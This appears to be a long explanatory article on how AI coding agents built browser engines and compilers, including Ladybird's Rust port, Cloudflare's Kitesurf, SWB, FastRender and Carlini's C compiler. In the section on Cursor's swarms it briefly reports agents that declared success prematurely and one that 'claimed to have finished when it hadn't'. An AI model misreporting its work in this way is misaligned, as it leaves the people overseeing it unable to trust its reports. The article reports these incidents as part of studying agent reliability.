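Rašić's goal was to read the BBC and Ars Technica, read and post on Hacker News, and use Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and GitHub in the browser. When Claude asked him a technical question, it also recommended an answer, and he always accepted it. He cannot read Rust and has never looked at the code.

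To decide how SWB should behave, Claude writes a small test page, opens it in Chromium and makes SWB match the result. On the BBC page, all 2,745 elements are within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. This is the most exact measurement of layout for any of these browsers. FastRender's agents compared images, but with a list of positions an agent can see which element is wrong and by how much.

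It is still one page, which Claude was working to get right. Positions also don't cover colours, fonts or what happens after a click. A site that Rašić didn't list could use a part of CSS that none of the listed sites need.

Claude ran only on the part of Rašić's $100-a-month subscription that he would otherwise have left unused, so the project cost him nothing extra. He estimates that the work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at list prices. In the first days, Claude used several agents in parallel, and they kept editing the same files and spending their time on conflicts. Rašić told it to finish one feature at a time, which was his only real intervention in how the work was done.

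After seven weeks SWB had about 400,000 lines of browser code, and the compiled program was 35 megabytes. That was more code than Ladybird had when it passed 79% of WPT, though line counts in Rust and C++ are not strictly comparable.

SWB differs most from FastRender and one-agent-one-browser in JavaScript, which it runs in its own engine, an interpreter without a JIT compiler. Rašić illustrated his account with a company's announcement on X, which needs scripts to build its pages. He reads ordinary websites in SWB and has added an "Open in SWB" entry to his main browser's menu, mostly for links he does not trust. SWB keeps cookies and other site data only in memory, so they are lost when he closes it. It runs only on Linux.

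Complex web applications often fail because they use a very large number of browser functions, such as those for storage, graphics and networking. Rašić expects that supporting most of them will take long, hard work.

SWB is the best of these browsers, and several differences could explain why. Its models were about ten months newer than GPT-5.2, the project ran for seven weeks, and it had an exact way to check layout. Rašić's list also kept Claude working on whole pages that a person wanted to read. Nobody has repeated the FastRender or one-agent-one-browser experiment with the newer models, so the effect of any one difference is unknown. Higher spending clearly isn't the explanation, since even the low estimate for FastRender is dozens of times what SWB would have cost.

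### No scores on the Web Platform Tests

None of the developers has published a WPT score for these browsers. Rašić ignores the suite because he cares only about the pages on his list. In January, Lawson was surprised that two simple engines built by agents made so little use of the tests, even though they are the best available description of what a browser should do.

Without scores, it is hard to say how far any of these browsers is from Ladybird. They run sample pages, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "done". SWB also works on a good number of sites people visit, according to one user, who chose the sites.

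A WPT pass percentage for SWB or FastRender would mean little without the list of test files behind it, as Cloudflare's figures for Kitesurf show. Cloudflare designed Kitesurf for AI agents to use, not as a trial of what agents can write, and decided to build it 12 weeks before the launch, according to *Introducing Kitesurf*. Cloudflare now reports over 235,000 passing WPT subtests, about a tenth of Chrome's count, yet lists coverage of 97% for the DOM, 96% for HTML and 99% for text encodings. Encoding tests alone make up so much of WPT that these percentages must refer to a selection of tests.

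### Smaller attempts

HiWave, another new engine written in Rust with AI assistance, came before FastRender. A developer announced it about two weeks before Willison tried FastRender.

The strictest rules are in *we (web engine)* (pierrelf.com), an experiment a developer set up to find the limits of Claude. It allows no outside Rust libraries, so Claude has to write even the parts that most browser makers borrow, such as encryption, font parsing and image decoding. This would be a questionable choice for a real browser, where home-made encryption is a risk, but it leaves little doubt about which code the agent wrote. The engine runs only on Macs with Apple's own processors, and it still calls the system's libraries for windows and graphics.

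The guide for agents in *we (web engine)* divides the program into separate packages for networking, HTML, CSS, the DOM, layout, text and so on, and states which packages may depend on which others. Software Improvement Group found this sort of structure lacking in FastRender. The code in *we* may not follow its guide, however.

The developer also planned to measure the JavaScript engine. *Test262 test harness and initial pass rate*, a task on pierrelf.com, was to build a test runner that starts with the core of the language, skips tests that need missing features and tracks the pass rate. Skipped tests would not count as failures, so the rate could look high while much of JavaScript was still missing. The task was still open and had no score.

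## What can agents add when engineers direct them?

In 2026, two teams of professional engineers controlled much more of the work than Rašić, who never looked at his browser's code, or Lin's team, which could stop FastRender's agents but not redirect them. The engineers chose what the agents should build and in what order, and set up ways to check the result. Ladybird's developers used agents on an engine that people had spent more than six years writing, while Cloudflare's used them to build Kitesurf, a new browser that relies on several existing components.

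### Two weeks to translate a JavaScript front end

Ladybird's developers had long wanted to replace C++ with a language that prevents memory errors. They tried Swift in 2024, made little progress and removed it in February 2026. They then adopted Rust, which they had rejected in 2024 because it is a poor fit for the web's deep object hierarchies.

In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes how he began the move to Rust with the front end of the JavaScript engine, which turns a script into bytecode. For the sample page's `1 + "2"`, a front end splits the text into three tokens, builds a small tree with the `+` at the top, and writes an instruction to add the two values. Kling left the interpreter, which carries out these instructions, in C++.

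Kling did the port with Claude Code and Codex. He decided what to port, in what order and what the Rust should look like, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. When the translation was complete, he had different models check it for mistakes several times. The port took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling thinks the same work would have taken him multiple months by hand, which would mean the agents made him at least four times as fast. This is his own guess, but he started the engine project and knows how long such work takes.

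Kling required the Rust front end to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ one. This is a stricter check than a conformance suite. Two front ends could write different instructions for `1 + "2"` that both give "12", and both would pass test262. Comparing the bytes shows the difference, and it works on any script, including scripts for which nobody has written a test. Kling browsed the web with both versions running side by side, so every site he visited became a test. The old front end was his oracle, a trusted program whose output shows the correct behaviour. He found no regressions in 52,898 test262 tests or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own, and no loss of speed.

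To match the old front end exactly, the agents had to reproduce any quirk it had, and the new code reads like translated C++, even in how it assigns temporary values to storage slots. Kling plans to simplify it once the team is ready to retire the original. Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default in February but kept a setting that switches back to C++.

### The rest of the engine follows

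In February, Kling expected porting to remain a sidetrack for a long time, with most development continuing in C++, but it went faster than that. In May the team finished moving the HTML parser to Rust, and Ladybird (2026) reports that it runs about 10% faster than the C++ parser. The team checked the new parser by comparing the DOM trees from both parsers on about 7,000 websites. In July the developers moved most of the style and layout code to Rust: selector matching, the cascade, animations, and then every layout method from ordinary blocks to vector graphics. CSS parsing and painting followed in August, according to Ladybird (2026).

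| Month (2026) | Main changes | WPT subtests passed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | JavaScript front end in Rust | 1,998,398 | 7,379 |
| March and April | New regular expression engine, rewritten interpreter | 2,067,263 | 68,865 |
| May | HTML and URL parsers in Rust | 2,075,546 | 8,283 |
| June | Sandboxes for helper programs; end of outside contributions | 2,078,912 | 3,366 |
| July | Most of style and layout in Rust | 2,079,020 | 108 |
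| August and September | CSS parsing and painting in Rust | About 2,109,000 | About 30,000 |
| October | JIT compiler, new WebAssembly engine, agents working through WPT | 2,184,722 | 75,650 |

In July the team replaced much of the code that decides how a page looks, and the score rose by 108. A careful port should change the score only slightly, because the new code does what the old code did. The benefit of the port came later. Ladybird (2026) gave two reasons for it: safety and the chance to spread work over several processor cores, which is much easier in a language that stops threads from interfering with each other.

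By October the team had put style and layout on a separate thread from scripts. If the sample page ran a script for three seconds, the paragraph would stay gray under the mouse in most browsers until the script finished. In Ladybird, the `p:hover` rule now turns it black immediately. Ladybird's developers know of no other browser that can do this.

### A JIT compiler, and five months of gains in five days

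The October work also included two components that no agent in the earlier experiments had attempted for a browser. The first is a JIT compiler for the JavaScript engine, which has a conventional design. While the interpreter runs a script, the engine records what kinds of values the script handles. A background compiler then produces machine code that relies on guesses, such as "this value is always an integer". If a guess turns out wrong, the engine goes back to the interpreter and compiles again. To find bugs, the developers used a program that generated scripts, ran each one in both the interpreter and the JIT compiler, and compared the results, this time with the interpreter as the oracle.

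The new WebAssembly engine scores about seven times as high as the old one on the benchmark programs that both can run. The developers also timed a PC emulator that runs inside a web page. It starts Linux in 1.8 seconds in Ladybird and 1.5 seconds in Chrome.

Ladybird (2026) attributes most of the month's gain on the Web Platform Tests to coding agents rather than to either component. The team gave the agents the test suite and asked them to fill in missing functionality. The number of subtests passed rose from about 2.12 million on 22 October to about 2.18 million on 27 October, through many small fixes. Over the whole month, the largest gains were about 30,000 subtests in CSS and 10,000 in text editing. On 26 October Ladybird overtook the preview version of Safari.

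Ladybird gained about 60,000 passes in those five days, as many as in five ordinary months of 2025, and closed about half the remaining gap to Chrome. The comparison somewhat overstates what the agents added, because Ladybird (2026) had made real websites its priority in January and stopped putting most of its effort into the score, so some failures that people could have fixed easily had probably piled up by October. Still, the developers had run out of easy fixes early in 2025. Agents are well suited to that situation because they can make hundreds of small fixes in parallel with little supervision, including ones that gain only 20 subtests and may not justify an engineer's afternoon.

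### How much of Ladybird did agents write?

Ladybird has published no figure for how much agents add. In its own accounts, it credits them with the JavaScript front end and most of October's gain on the tests, and Kling says that the team uses AI tools every day. It is unclear from the reports on the HTML parser, the style and layout code, the JIT compiler and the WebAssembly engine whether people or agents wrote that code.

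The amount of code suggests that agents wrote much more than the two credited pieces. Ladybird merged 197 changes in December 2025, 324 in January, 347 in February and 464 in May. *Ladybird’s first alpha release* (Willison, 2026) reproduces GitHub's chart of weekly commits, which stays low for the first half of the year and then climbs steeply from July to a peak in late October. The full-time team is small and, according to Ladybird, stable in size, and since June nobody else has been able to contribute code. A team of stable size therefore produced several times as many commits as before, most likely because it used agents more. Commits vary a lot in size, so the chart can't show what percentage of the code agents wrote.

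Willison had not seen Kling name the models behind the October jump. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so it can't have been among them unless the team had early access.

### Closing the project to outside code

Agents also changed who may work on the browser. On 5 June 2026, Ladybird closed all open pull requests from the public and announced that only its maintainers could submit changes. It also ruled out patches sent by email or in bug reports. In February, 34 people had contributed code.

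In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) explains that open-source projects have always learned whom to trust from the patches people send. A large patch used to take a lot of work, so it was reasonable evidence of good faith. An honest volunteer or an attacker trying to win the maintainers' confidence can now use an agent to produce one with little effort, and one well-hidden vulnerability is enough to endanger a browser's users. Kling wants the people who add code to Ladybird to be the ones who will answer for it, though he doesn't object to generated code as such. The project still welcomes bug reports, tests of websites and security reports.

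Agents reduced the work of writing code for Ladybird, but they also made it riskier to accept code from strangers. The team could benefit only on changes that its own engineers could judge.

### The alpha

Ladybird released its alpha on 23 November 2026 for Linux and Macs with Apple processors. In *Ladybird is now in alpha*, Kling (2026) warns that some websites won't work and the browser will sometimes crash. He makes no promises about security and invites specialists to break into it and tell the team how.

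Willison found Ladybird fast, and most of the websites he tried worked. It also ran his more demanding pages, including one that compresses video inside the browser. The only failure he met was on a page that called a function for background scripts, which Ladybird's developers had already noted in the code as missing. Infobae's *Ladybird, un navegador creado desde cero sin usar el motor de Chrome* (2026) reports a less favorable review from the site OMG! Ubuntu, whose tester saw even a low-resolution YouTube video stutter and considered the browser unsuitable for Netflix or Spotify. The alpha does not support extensions.

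In 2024, before any of the project's developers used coding agents, they already planned to release an alpha in 2026, so agents did not bring the date forward. Agents probably let the team get more done before the alpha, since the 2024 plan did not include translating most of the engine into Rust, and the developers had once decided against a JIT compiler altogether.

### Kitesurf: twelve weeks and a list of failing tests

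Cloudflare hosts websites and programs for other companies, and sells access to browsers that AI agents can control remotely. Those browsers are copies of Chromium, which use a lot of memory. An engineer asked an agent to adapt obscura, a small browser engine written in Rust, to run on Cloudflare's platform instead. The attempt went badly until the engineers gave the agent a solid plan and a clear definition of success. The resulting rough version persuaded Cloudflare to develop a full product, with a first commit in May 2026.

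Kitesurf is a new product, but most of its engine is borrowed. It uses Blitz, a modular browser engine, to parse HTML, lay out pages and paint them. Stylo, Servo's style engine, handles the CSS. Scripts run directly in V8, the JavaScript engine that Cloudflare's platform is built on. The platform doesn't let scripts turn text into new code while they run, so Kitesurf uses another JavaScript engine, Boa, for those cases. In a comment quoted by InfoQ (2026), Blitz's creator, Nico Burns, said he had been working on Blitz for two and a half years and had no part in Kitesurf. Kitesurf's twelve weeks therefore leave out most of the time its engine took, just as Chrome's 29 months leave out the work on WebKit.

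Much of the work left for the agents was connecting V8 to Blitz so that scripts could find and change parts of a page. The engineers designed the architecture, chose features from the Web Platform Tests, decided their order and assigned them to agents, whose goal was to make the failing tests pass. The engineers also reviewed the agents' approaches. Because the test suite doesn't show whether real sites work, they ran scripted visits to real websites in both Kitesurf and Chromium and compared the screenshots at every step.

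The log of test runs that Cloudflare (2026) published shows the pace in the first month:

| Time | Files passed | Subtests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May, 00:53 | 3 of 24 | 789 of 1,605 |
| 5 May, 03:14 | 11 of 24 | 1,411 of 1,605 |
| 5 May, 10:03 | 18 of 24 | 2,950 of 3,087 |
| 5 June, 01:30 | 157 of 226 | 9,353 of 10,283 |
| Launch, after 12 weeks | Not reported | Over 215,000 |
| Later in 2026 | Not reported | Over 235,000 |

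A few changes account for most of the early gains. The number of passing subtests rose by 597 between two runs 40 minutes apart on the first night. Most of these must have come from one test file on element classes, which had 690 failing subtests, while all the other files together had about a hundred. A few hours later, another file stopped crashing and added 1,482 passing subtests. Other repairs were small but necessary. For example, a script that looks up the same paragraph twice must get the same object both times, and fixing this gained nine subtests.

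The total then grew more than twentyfold between early June and the launch. Some of that growth came from running more of the suite, so it doesn't mean the agents became twenty times as productive. Where Blitz, Stylo or V8 already provided the features being tested, adding a folder of tests could bring thousands of passes with little effort. At launch Cloudflare spoke of adding hundreds of passing tests a week, but it must have averaged more than a thousand a week to reach 235,000 by early December.

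Cloudflare could build a less complete browser than Ladybird because Kitesurf's users are programs. Kitesurf can't play video, show WebGL graphics, pass the checks that some sites use to block bots, or stay logged in to a site for long, and its layout may be slightly off. To take a screenshot, it uses about a third of the processor time and a fifth of the memory that Chromium needs, but takes 1.8 times as long.

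Cloudflare has since published the source code, as it announced in *Kitesurf is now open source*. Developers can run a copy on their own machines or, according to Help Net Security's *You can now self-host Kitesurf, Cloudflare’s open-source browser for AI agents*, on a paid Cloudflare account.

### Why a port is easier than a new implementation

Kling's two-week port was much smaller than the port of Bun, a program that, like Node, runs JavaScript outside a browser. Jarred Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he moved about 535,000 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, against fewer than 2,000 for Kling. Kling may have been slower partly because he steered his agents in small steps. Bun also takes its JavaScript engine from WebKit, so the port did not include one.

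At Bun's rate, an agent could translate SWB's 400,000 lines in just over a week, though Claude needed seven weeks of spare capacity to write them. Translation is faster partly because the existing code already contains answers to questions that a specification leaves open. For example, CSS 2.1 leaves the width of the sample page's paragraph undefined, but an agent translating Ladybird's layout code only has to copy the calculation.

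A port also starts with a working architecture. Terzian's main complaint about FastRender was that its agents had designed the rendering loop wrongly, and a port inherits a loop that works. Engineers can divide the job by file or component because they know in advance what each piece must do, and they can run the old program beside the new one on any input. Willison argued after Kling's port that a trusted implementation to compare against makes work with agents much safer.

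A port can still take a lot of work when the new environment is very different. In July 2026 the company Puter got Firefox to run inside another browser by compiling it to WebAssembly. Its developers estimated that the Claude tokens would cost about $25,000 at list prices, roughly three times the estimate for writing SWB, but they paid much less through a subscription. They chose Firefox because it runs well as a single process, and they had to send all its network traffic through their own server because a web page cannot open arbitrary connections.

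Porting also doesn't add features that the original code lacks. Ladybird was missing the same features after the July translation as before it, and the October agents had to write them because there was no code to translate.

Even when there is no source code to translate, engineers can give agents some of the advantages of a port by using the behavior of existing browsers as a reference. Cheng Lou, who formerly worked on the React library, built Pretext, which predicts how tall a paragraph will be without having the browser lay it out. Over several weeks, he had Claude Code and Codex measure text in real browsers at many widths and correct the library against the results. Ladybird's developers used a similar method in July for undo and redo. No standard specifies how many keystrokes a single "undo" should remove, so they ran a huge editing test in other browsers, recorded the page and the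 cursor position after each run, and made Ladybird match the recordings.

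## Why do web standards suit coding agents?

Web standards come with clear specifications and tests, and Lawson thinks agents do their best work when they have both. Ladybird's undo recordings, Kitesurf's failing tests and Lawson's overnight run all let agents check, without asking anyone, whether their last change was right. Most software projects lack such a check, so somebody has to look at the result and decide whether it is what they wanted.

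### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent is writing an HTML parser, and the sample page's misnested paragraph, `<p>1<b>2<i>3</b>4</i>5</p>`, comes out with a 4 that isn't italic.

1. The agent picks this case from the list of failing tests. The correct tree in the test file shows that the agent's own tree lacks the second `i` element.
2. It reads the rule that the test checks. Before a parser adds ordinary text to the page, the HTML Standard requires it to reopen any formatting element still on its list. The agent's code adds the text straight away.
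3. It adds the missing step.
4. It reruns the suite. The test passes, probably along with others that failed for the same reason. But if the agent put the step in a function that handles all text, including the contents of `<style>`, an unclosed `b` from earlier in the page could now turn up inside a stylesheet, and some tests that used to pass would fail.
5. If nothing broke, the agent saves the change and takes the next failure. Otherwise it narrows the change or throws it away.

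When the tests catch a bad idea, the agent loses only one iteration. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the checker must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave.

Rerunning the tests is the slow step. Carlini found that Claude has no sense of time and will run tests for hours, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise a regression, but different agents got different samples, so together they covered the whole suite. Seconds_0's repair contest also used a fixed sample, but no other samples covered the rest of the suite.

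### Fresh sessions and written notes

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a coding session, source files, test output and the agent's own failed attempts fill the window, and Lawson finds that the work gets worse the longer a session lasts.

The usual remedy is a crude script like Lawson's, which is 24 lines long. Whenever the agent stops, the script starts another with the same instructions and no memory of the last. Programmers call this a Ralph Wiggum loop, after a character in *The Simpsons*. Carlini's was meant to run forever, but Claude once ended it by accident when it killed every Bash process on its machine, including the loop.

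Whatever the next session needs must therefore be in the project's files. Lawson told Claude to write down how to run the tests and to comment on the tricky or impossible ones in its list of results. The test program wrote that list, so a new session could choose its task without running anything. When Carlini's agents got stuck, they often recorded the approaches that had failed. Carlini cut the test output to a few lines and sent the rest to a log, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search would find both.

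Notes go out of date, and long ones fill the context window again. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor's agents had to rewrite their notes file frequently instead of adding to it. Cursor later gave its agents a shared Field Guide, which they edit themselves within a fixed number of lines (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*).

Agents have to reread some material after every restart, and on a large project they spend significant time finding their way around. Conformance tests reduce this work, because a failing test and the specification rule it checks contain most of what a new agent needs to know. An agent fixing the misnested `b` doesn't need to know how an earlier agent handled table widths.

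### Easy to check, with few new ideas

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues more generally that agents do far better on software engineering (SWE) tasks when the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs few ideas that aren't already on the internet.

He expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. He estimated that the public models of March 2026 had a 50% horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on tasks of this kind. That was about 20 times their horizon on the broader set of tasks used by METR, an independent evaluator, whereas he had expected about four times. He thought their horizon at 90% success was much shorter.

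Easy checking lets AI companies train models on a task, since a program can score every attempt. It also lets an agent score its own attempts and try again after a mistake. Greenblatt sees a large drop in performance between tasks that an agent can check itself and tasks that only its trainers can check, and a much smaller drop from there to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, agents' ability to check their own work matters more than training on checkable tasks.

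His own trials fit the argument. He ran agents on two very large software projects that he says would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and judged that they did 3 to 12 months' worth. He guided them for an hour or two at the start and occasionally nudged them when they stopped too early. He has not said what the projects were, so nobody else can check the estimate. On a research task that involved improving something experts had already optimised, the agents made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

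Web standards suit coding agents about as well as any large software project can. Agents can check their work against WPT and test262, and several finished engines show that the work is possible and how to do it.

### Months of work, or a few days many times over?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that such results show a horizon of months. The commenter proposed measuring instead how long each person would have to stay on a project for it to get finished if an unlimited supply of people took turns. To rebuild an existing program that has tests, a newcomer could pick a failing test, look at what the original does, write the missing code and rerun the tests, much as an agent does. A few days each might be enough, in which case the agents' horizon would also be a few days, applied many times over. The commenter added that a huge team of such people would make many mistakes where there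 were no tests and would leave code that is hard to maintain, which is roughly how the agents' large projects have turned out.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely on that measure. But he said even a horizon that short could have large effects, because agents are already far better than people at picking up a complicated project from written notes.

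Two experiments could help distinguish these readings. The first would fix the total budget and vary how long each session lasts. If hour-long sessions produced as good an engine as sessions of several days, short sessions would be enough. The second would compare jobs that take people equally long but differ in how easily they divide into smaller tasks, such as six months of adding built-in JavaScript functions and six months of designing a garbage collector that works while scripts run. An agent with a real horizon of months should do about as well on both, while one with a horizon of days should fail at the garbage collector much more often.

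Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, comes close to such a test but doesn't settle the question. Agents must rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code and match the original output exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. But gotree has more than 40 commands, so much of the work probably splits into about 40 smaller jobs. When The Decoder covered the benchmark, Opus 4.7 had the best score, 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs. Epoch AI sorts the programs by size, but for this question it would be more useful to know whether the failures were the largest programs or the most tangled ones.

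### Keeping many agents apart

Work that divides into small pieces can be shared among many agents, but someone has to keep them from interfering with one another. Lin began FastRender with a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5. He asked it for a detailed plan and kept telling it to continue, but it lost track of what it was doing and often stopped to declare success.

Cursor first gave every agent in a group the same status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, and a lock kept two agents from taking the same task. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or crashed while holding it. Lin reports that twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then dropped the lock and made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That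 reduced the waiting, but no agent was responsible for the whole project, and they all avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead.

Cursor replaced this with separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers carried them out without talking to one another, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin describes several more revisions, including one that had to wait for the slowest worker and another in which a single agent planned, supervised, reviewed and merged everything. That agent slept at random, did the workers' jobs itself and claimed to have finished when it hadn't.

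In the final design, a root planner owns the project and hands parts of it to subplanners, which can divide them further. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends its planner a report with any doubts and discoveries. Lin removed the judge because by then the agents followed instructions well enough without it. He also removed an "integrator" that checked every merge because hundreds of workers were queuing behind it.

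Even this design wasted a great deal of effort. In July 2026, Cursor compared it with a successor on a different job, rebuilding the SQLite database in Rust from its 835-page manual, and scored the results on a test suite the agents didn't know about. Lin gives these figures for the runs in which Grok 4.5 did all the work:

| | Old swarm, stopped before two hours | New swarm, four hours |
|---|---|---|
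| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Rust packages | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

Across four combinations of models, the new swarm scored 73% to 85% after four hours, and the old one scored 11% to 77%. All four new runs later reached 100%. In the new system, planners make the design decisions themselves, never leave the same question to two subordinates, and record their decisions in shared documents that the code refers to. A neutral agent settles merge conflicts, and another breaks up files that grow too large. Cursor introduced these changes together, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered most.

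Workers used over 90% of the tokens in most runs, so their price matters. A run with Opus 4.8 as the planner and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as the worker cost $1,339, while a run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. A run with Fable 5 and no cheaper model cost $20,057, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, though Cursor graded that run only informally.

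With SWB, by contrast, Rašić limited Claude to one feature at a time, because conflicts between the first parallel agents had taken so much effort to deal with that he thought the project would collapse. Claude has to write, review, merge and test each feature before it starts the next. It still passes parts of a feature to other agents to keep its own context window clear. The slower pace mattered little to Rašić because he was in no hurry.

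Parallel agents seem to help most when a project already has a settled structure and a long list of unrelated failures. Ladybird's agents had both in October, as did Fable 5's helpers when they repaired its JavaScript engine. Using helpers had slightly hurt Fable 5 when it started from an empty folder. The new swarm on SQLite settled on its nine packages early in the run.

### Sixteen agents, one compiler and an oracle

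Carlini's experiment shows what happens when agents run out of unrelated failures to fix. Early in 2026, he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust, with the goal of compiling the Linux kernel. The agents had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library.

No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task, such as parsing `if` statements, by creating a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system Git refused the later claim, and that agent chose another task. These locks worked better than Cursor's, probably because each task had its own lock, so agents didn't have to wait for a single file. A few agents had ongoing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or criticising its design.

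The agents made good progress while there were many separate tests to fix. Once they passed 99% of the tests, each agent moved on to compiling a different small open-source program. Then they reached the kernel, where the only test was whether it started. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so the group was no faster than a single agent.

Carlini got the agents unstuck by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as an oracle. Suppose the kernel had eight files and Claude's compiler got the sixth one wrong. GCC compiles files 1 to 4 and Claude's compiler does 5 to 8. The kernel fails, so the fault is in files 5 to 8. GCC takes over 7 and 8, and the kernel still fails. GCC takes over 6 as well, and the kernel works, so the fault is in file 6. The real kernel has thousands of files, and Claude's compiler got many of them wrong. Because the files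 for GCC were chosen at random, different agents found different bugs and could work on them at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents had to search further to find those.

The episode supports the commenter's interpretation of the time horizon. The agents had already written most of a compiler when they got stuck, so the project's size alone hadn't stopped them. They got stuck when the failures were no longer separate, and a person worked out how to separate them. The sessions were also short, averaging about 70,000 output tokens.

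The agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler builds a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, and also compiles SQLite, FFmpeg and the game *Doom*.

Then progress stalled. Starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it hands that part to GCC. Claude's assembler and linker, which produce the final program file, were still unreliable. The programs its compiler produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked, even after he added automatic regression checks. With Opus 4.5, the compiler had been unable to compile any large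 project, so this was still a large improvement in one model generation, and newer models have come out since.

SWB's comparison with Chromium breaks a failure into smaller parts in much the same way, by listing the misplaced elements on a page that looks wrong.

### Where the loop stops helping

Some parts of a browser don't come with a useful failing test. The most important is the structure of the engine, because almost all the other code depends on it. Lin concedes that FastRender's first simple version, which ignored scripts, settled on an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and he blames his own instructions. A program that lays out a page once and stops can show the sample page's five digits perfectly, but it may have no place to record which parts of the page to work out again when a click adds "12". In a later run, the agents split the code into many self-contained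 packages, which broke it badly, but they had it working again within a few days. Agents can therefore repair a poor structure if someone recognises it as poor. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language, drew a similar lesson from Carlini's compiler, that design becomes more important as AI automates the writing of code.

Agents can also learn to leave the central code alone even when it needs to change, as Cursor found. Its newer swarm lets them break that code on purpose, with a comment explaining why.

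Concurrency, where several threads run at once, undermines the fourth step of the loop. If two threads sometimes end up waiting for each other forever, the same code can pass the suite on one run and hang on the next. A fault that appears once in a thousand runs will get past nearly every rerun, and when it does appear, the agent may discard a harmless change it just made. Greenblatt lists concurrent systems among the kinds of software that are much harder to build in small steps. In FastRender, Lin saw agents write code that leaked memory or locked up. A person would have noticed, but the agents often didn't, and Cursor had to give them tools for managing runaway processes. Rust's compiler rejects some threading mistakes before the code runs, but it doesn't prevent threads from waiting for each other. Browsers depend heavily on threads for speed, and Ladybird now runs scripts in one and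 layout in another.

Missing tests are easier to make up for when there is something to compare the output against. After Stenström's parser had passed its entire test suite, his generator of broken pages still made it crash, so he had the agent fix each crash and add a test for it. This worked because a crash is known to be wrong without looking anything up. According to Willison, the tests for Pretext, a text-measuring library, laid out the whole of *The Great Gatsby* in several browsers, and later long documents in Thai, Arabic and other languages.

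Tests and specifications also don't show which features people need most. When Cursor's instructions emphasised implementing the specifications, the agents spent a lot of effort on features that pages rarely use, and they paid too little attention to speed until Cursor set time limits. Rašić's list of websites gave Claude priorities from the start, because Claude could postpone any feature that none of those sites used.

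## Do agents work from the specification or from memory?

The source code of Chromium, Firefox, WebKit, Ladybird, Servo, QuickJS and most small engines is public. AI companies train their models on enormous collections of public code, so the models behind today's coding agents have very probably seen all of it. When an agent's HTML parser builds the right tree for the sample page's misnested tags, the agent may have followed the HTML Standard, or the model may have learned the answer in training from one of the many parsers that already handle the case. A passing test doesn't show which of these happened.

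Whether agents work from the specification or from memory matters for predicting how they would handle a standard that nobody has implemented, and for deciding whether their code is free of other people's copyright. It hardly matters to someone who just wants a working browser.

### What each project could consult

The projects gave their agents very different things to work with. A dash marks something that the developers did not report supplying or forbidding.

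| Project | Specification | Tests | Finished program to compare with | Existing source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawson's IndexedDB | Supplied | All of the chosen WPT files | – | – |
| JustHTML, released version | – | All of html5lib-tests | – | html5ever |
| SWE-AGI | Supplied | 10% of them | – | Web search allowed |
| Seconds_0's JavaScript contest | ECMA-262, plus MDN | All of test262 | – | Forbidden |
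| FastRender | Supplied | Reference images of pages | – | No rule; agents used Servo and Chromium as guides |
| one-agent-one-browser | – | – | – | No third-party Rust libraries |
| SWB | – | Pages that Claude wrote itself | Chromium | Copying forbidden |
| Ladybird's JavaScript front end | – | test262 and Ladybird's own | The C++ front end | The C++ front end |
| Kitesurf | – | WPT | Chromium | Blitz, Stylo and V8 built in |
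| Carlini's C compiler | – | Several suites | GCC | No internet access |

Only Seconds_0 and Carlini tried to keep the agents from seeing any existing implementations. Seconds_0 set a rule and then checked the session logs. Carlini cut off the internet, so he didn't have to rely on the agents following a rule. Rašić's rule for SWB lets Claude study how Chromium behaves but not copy its code. He can't read Rust, so he relies on Claude's own record of its outside sources.

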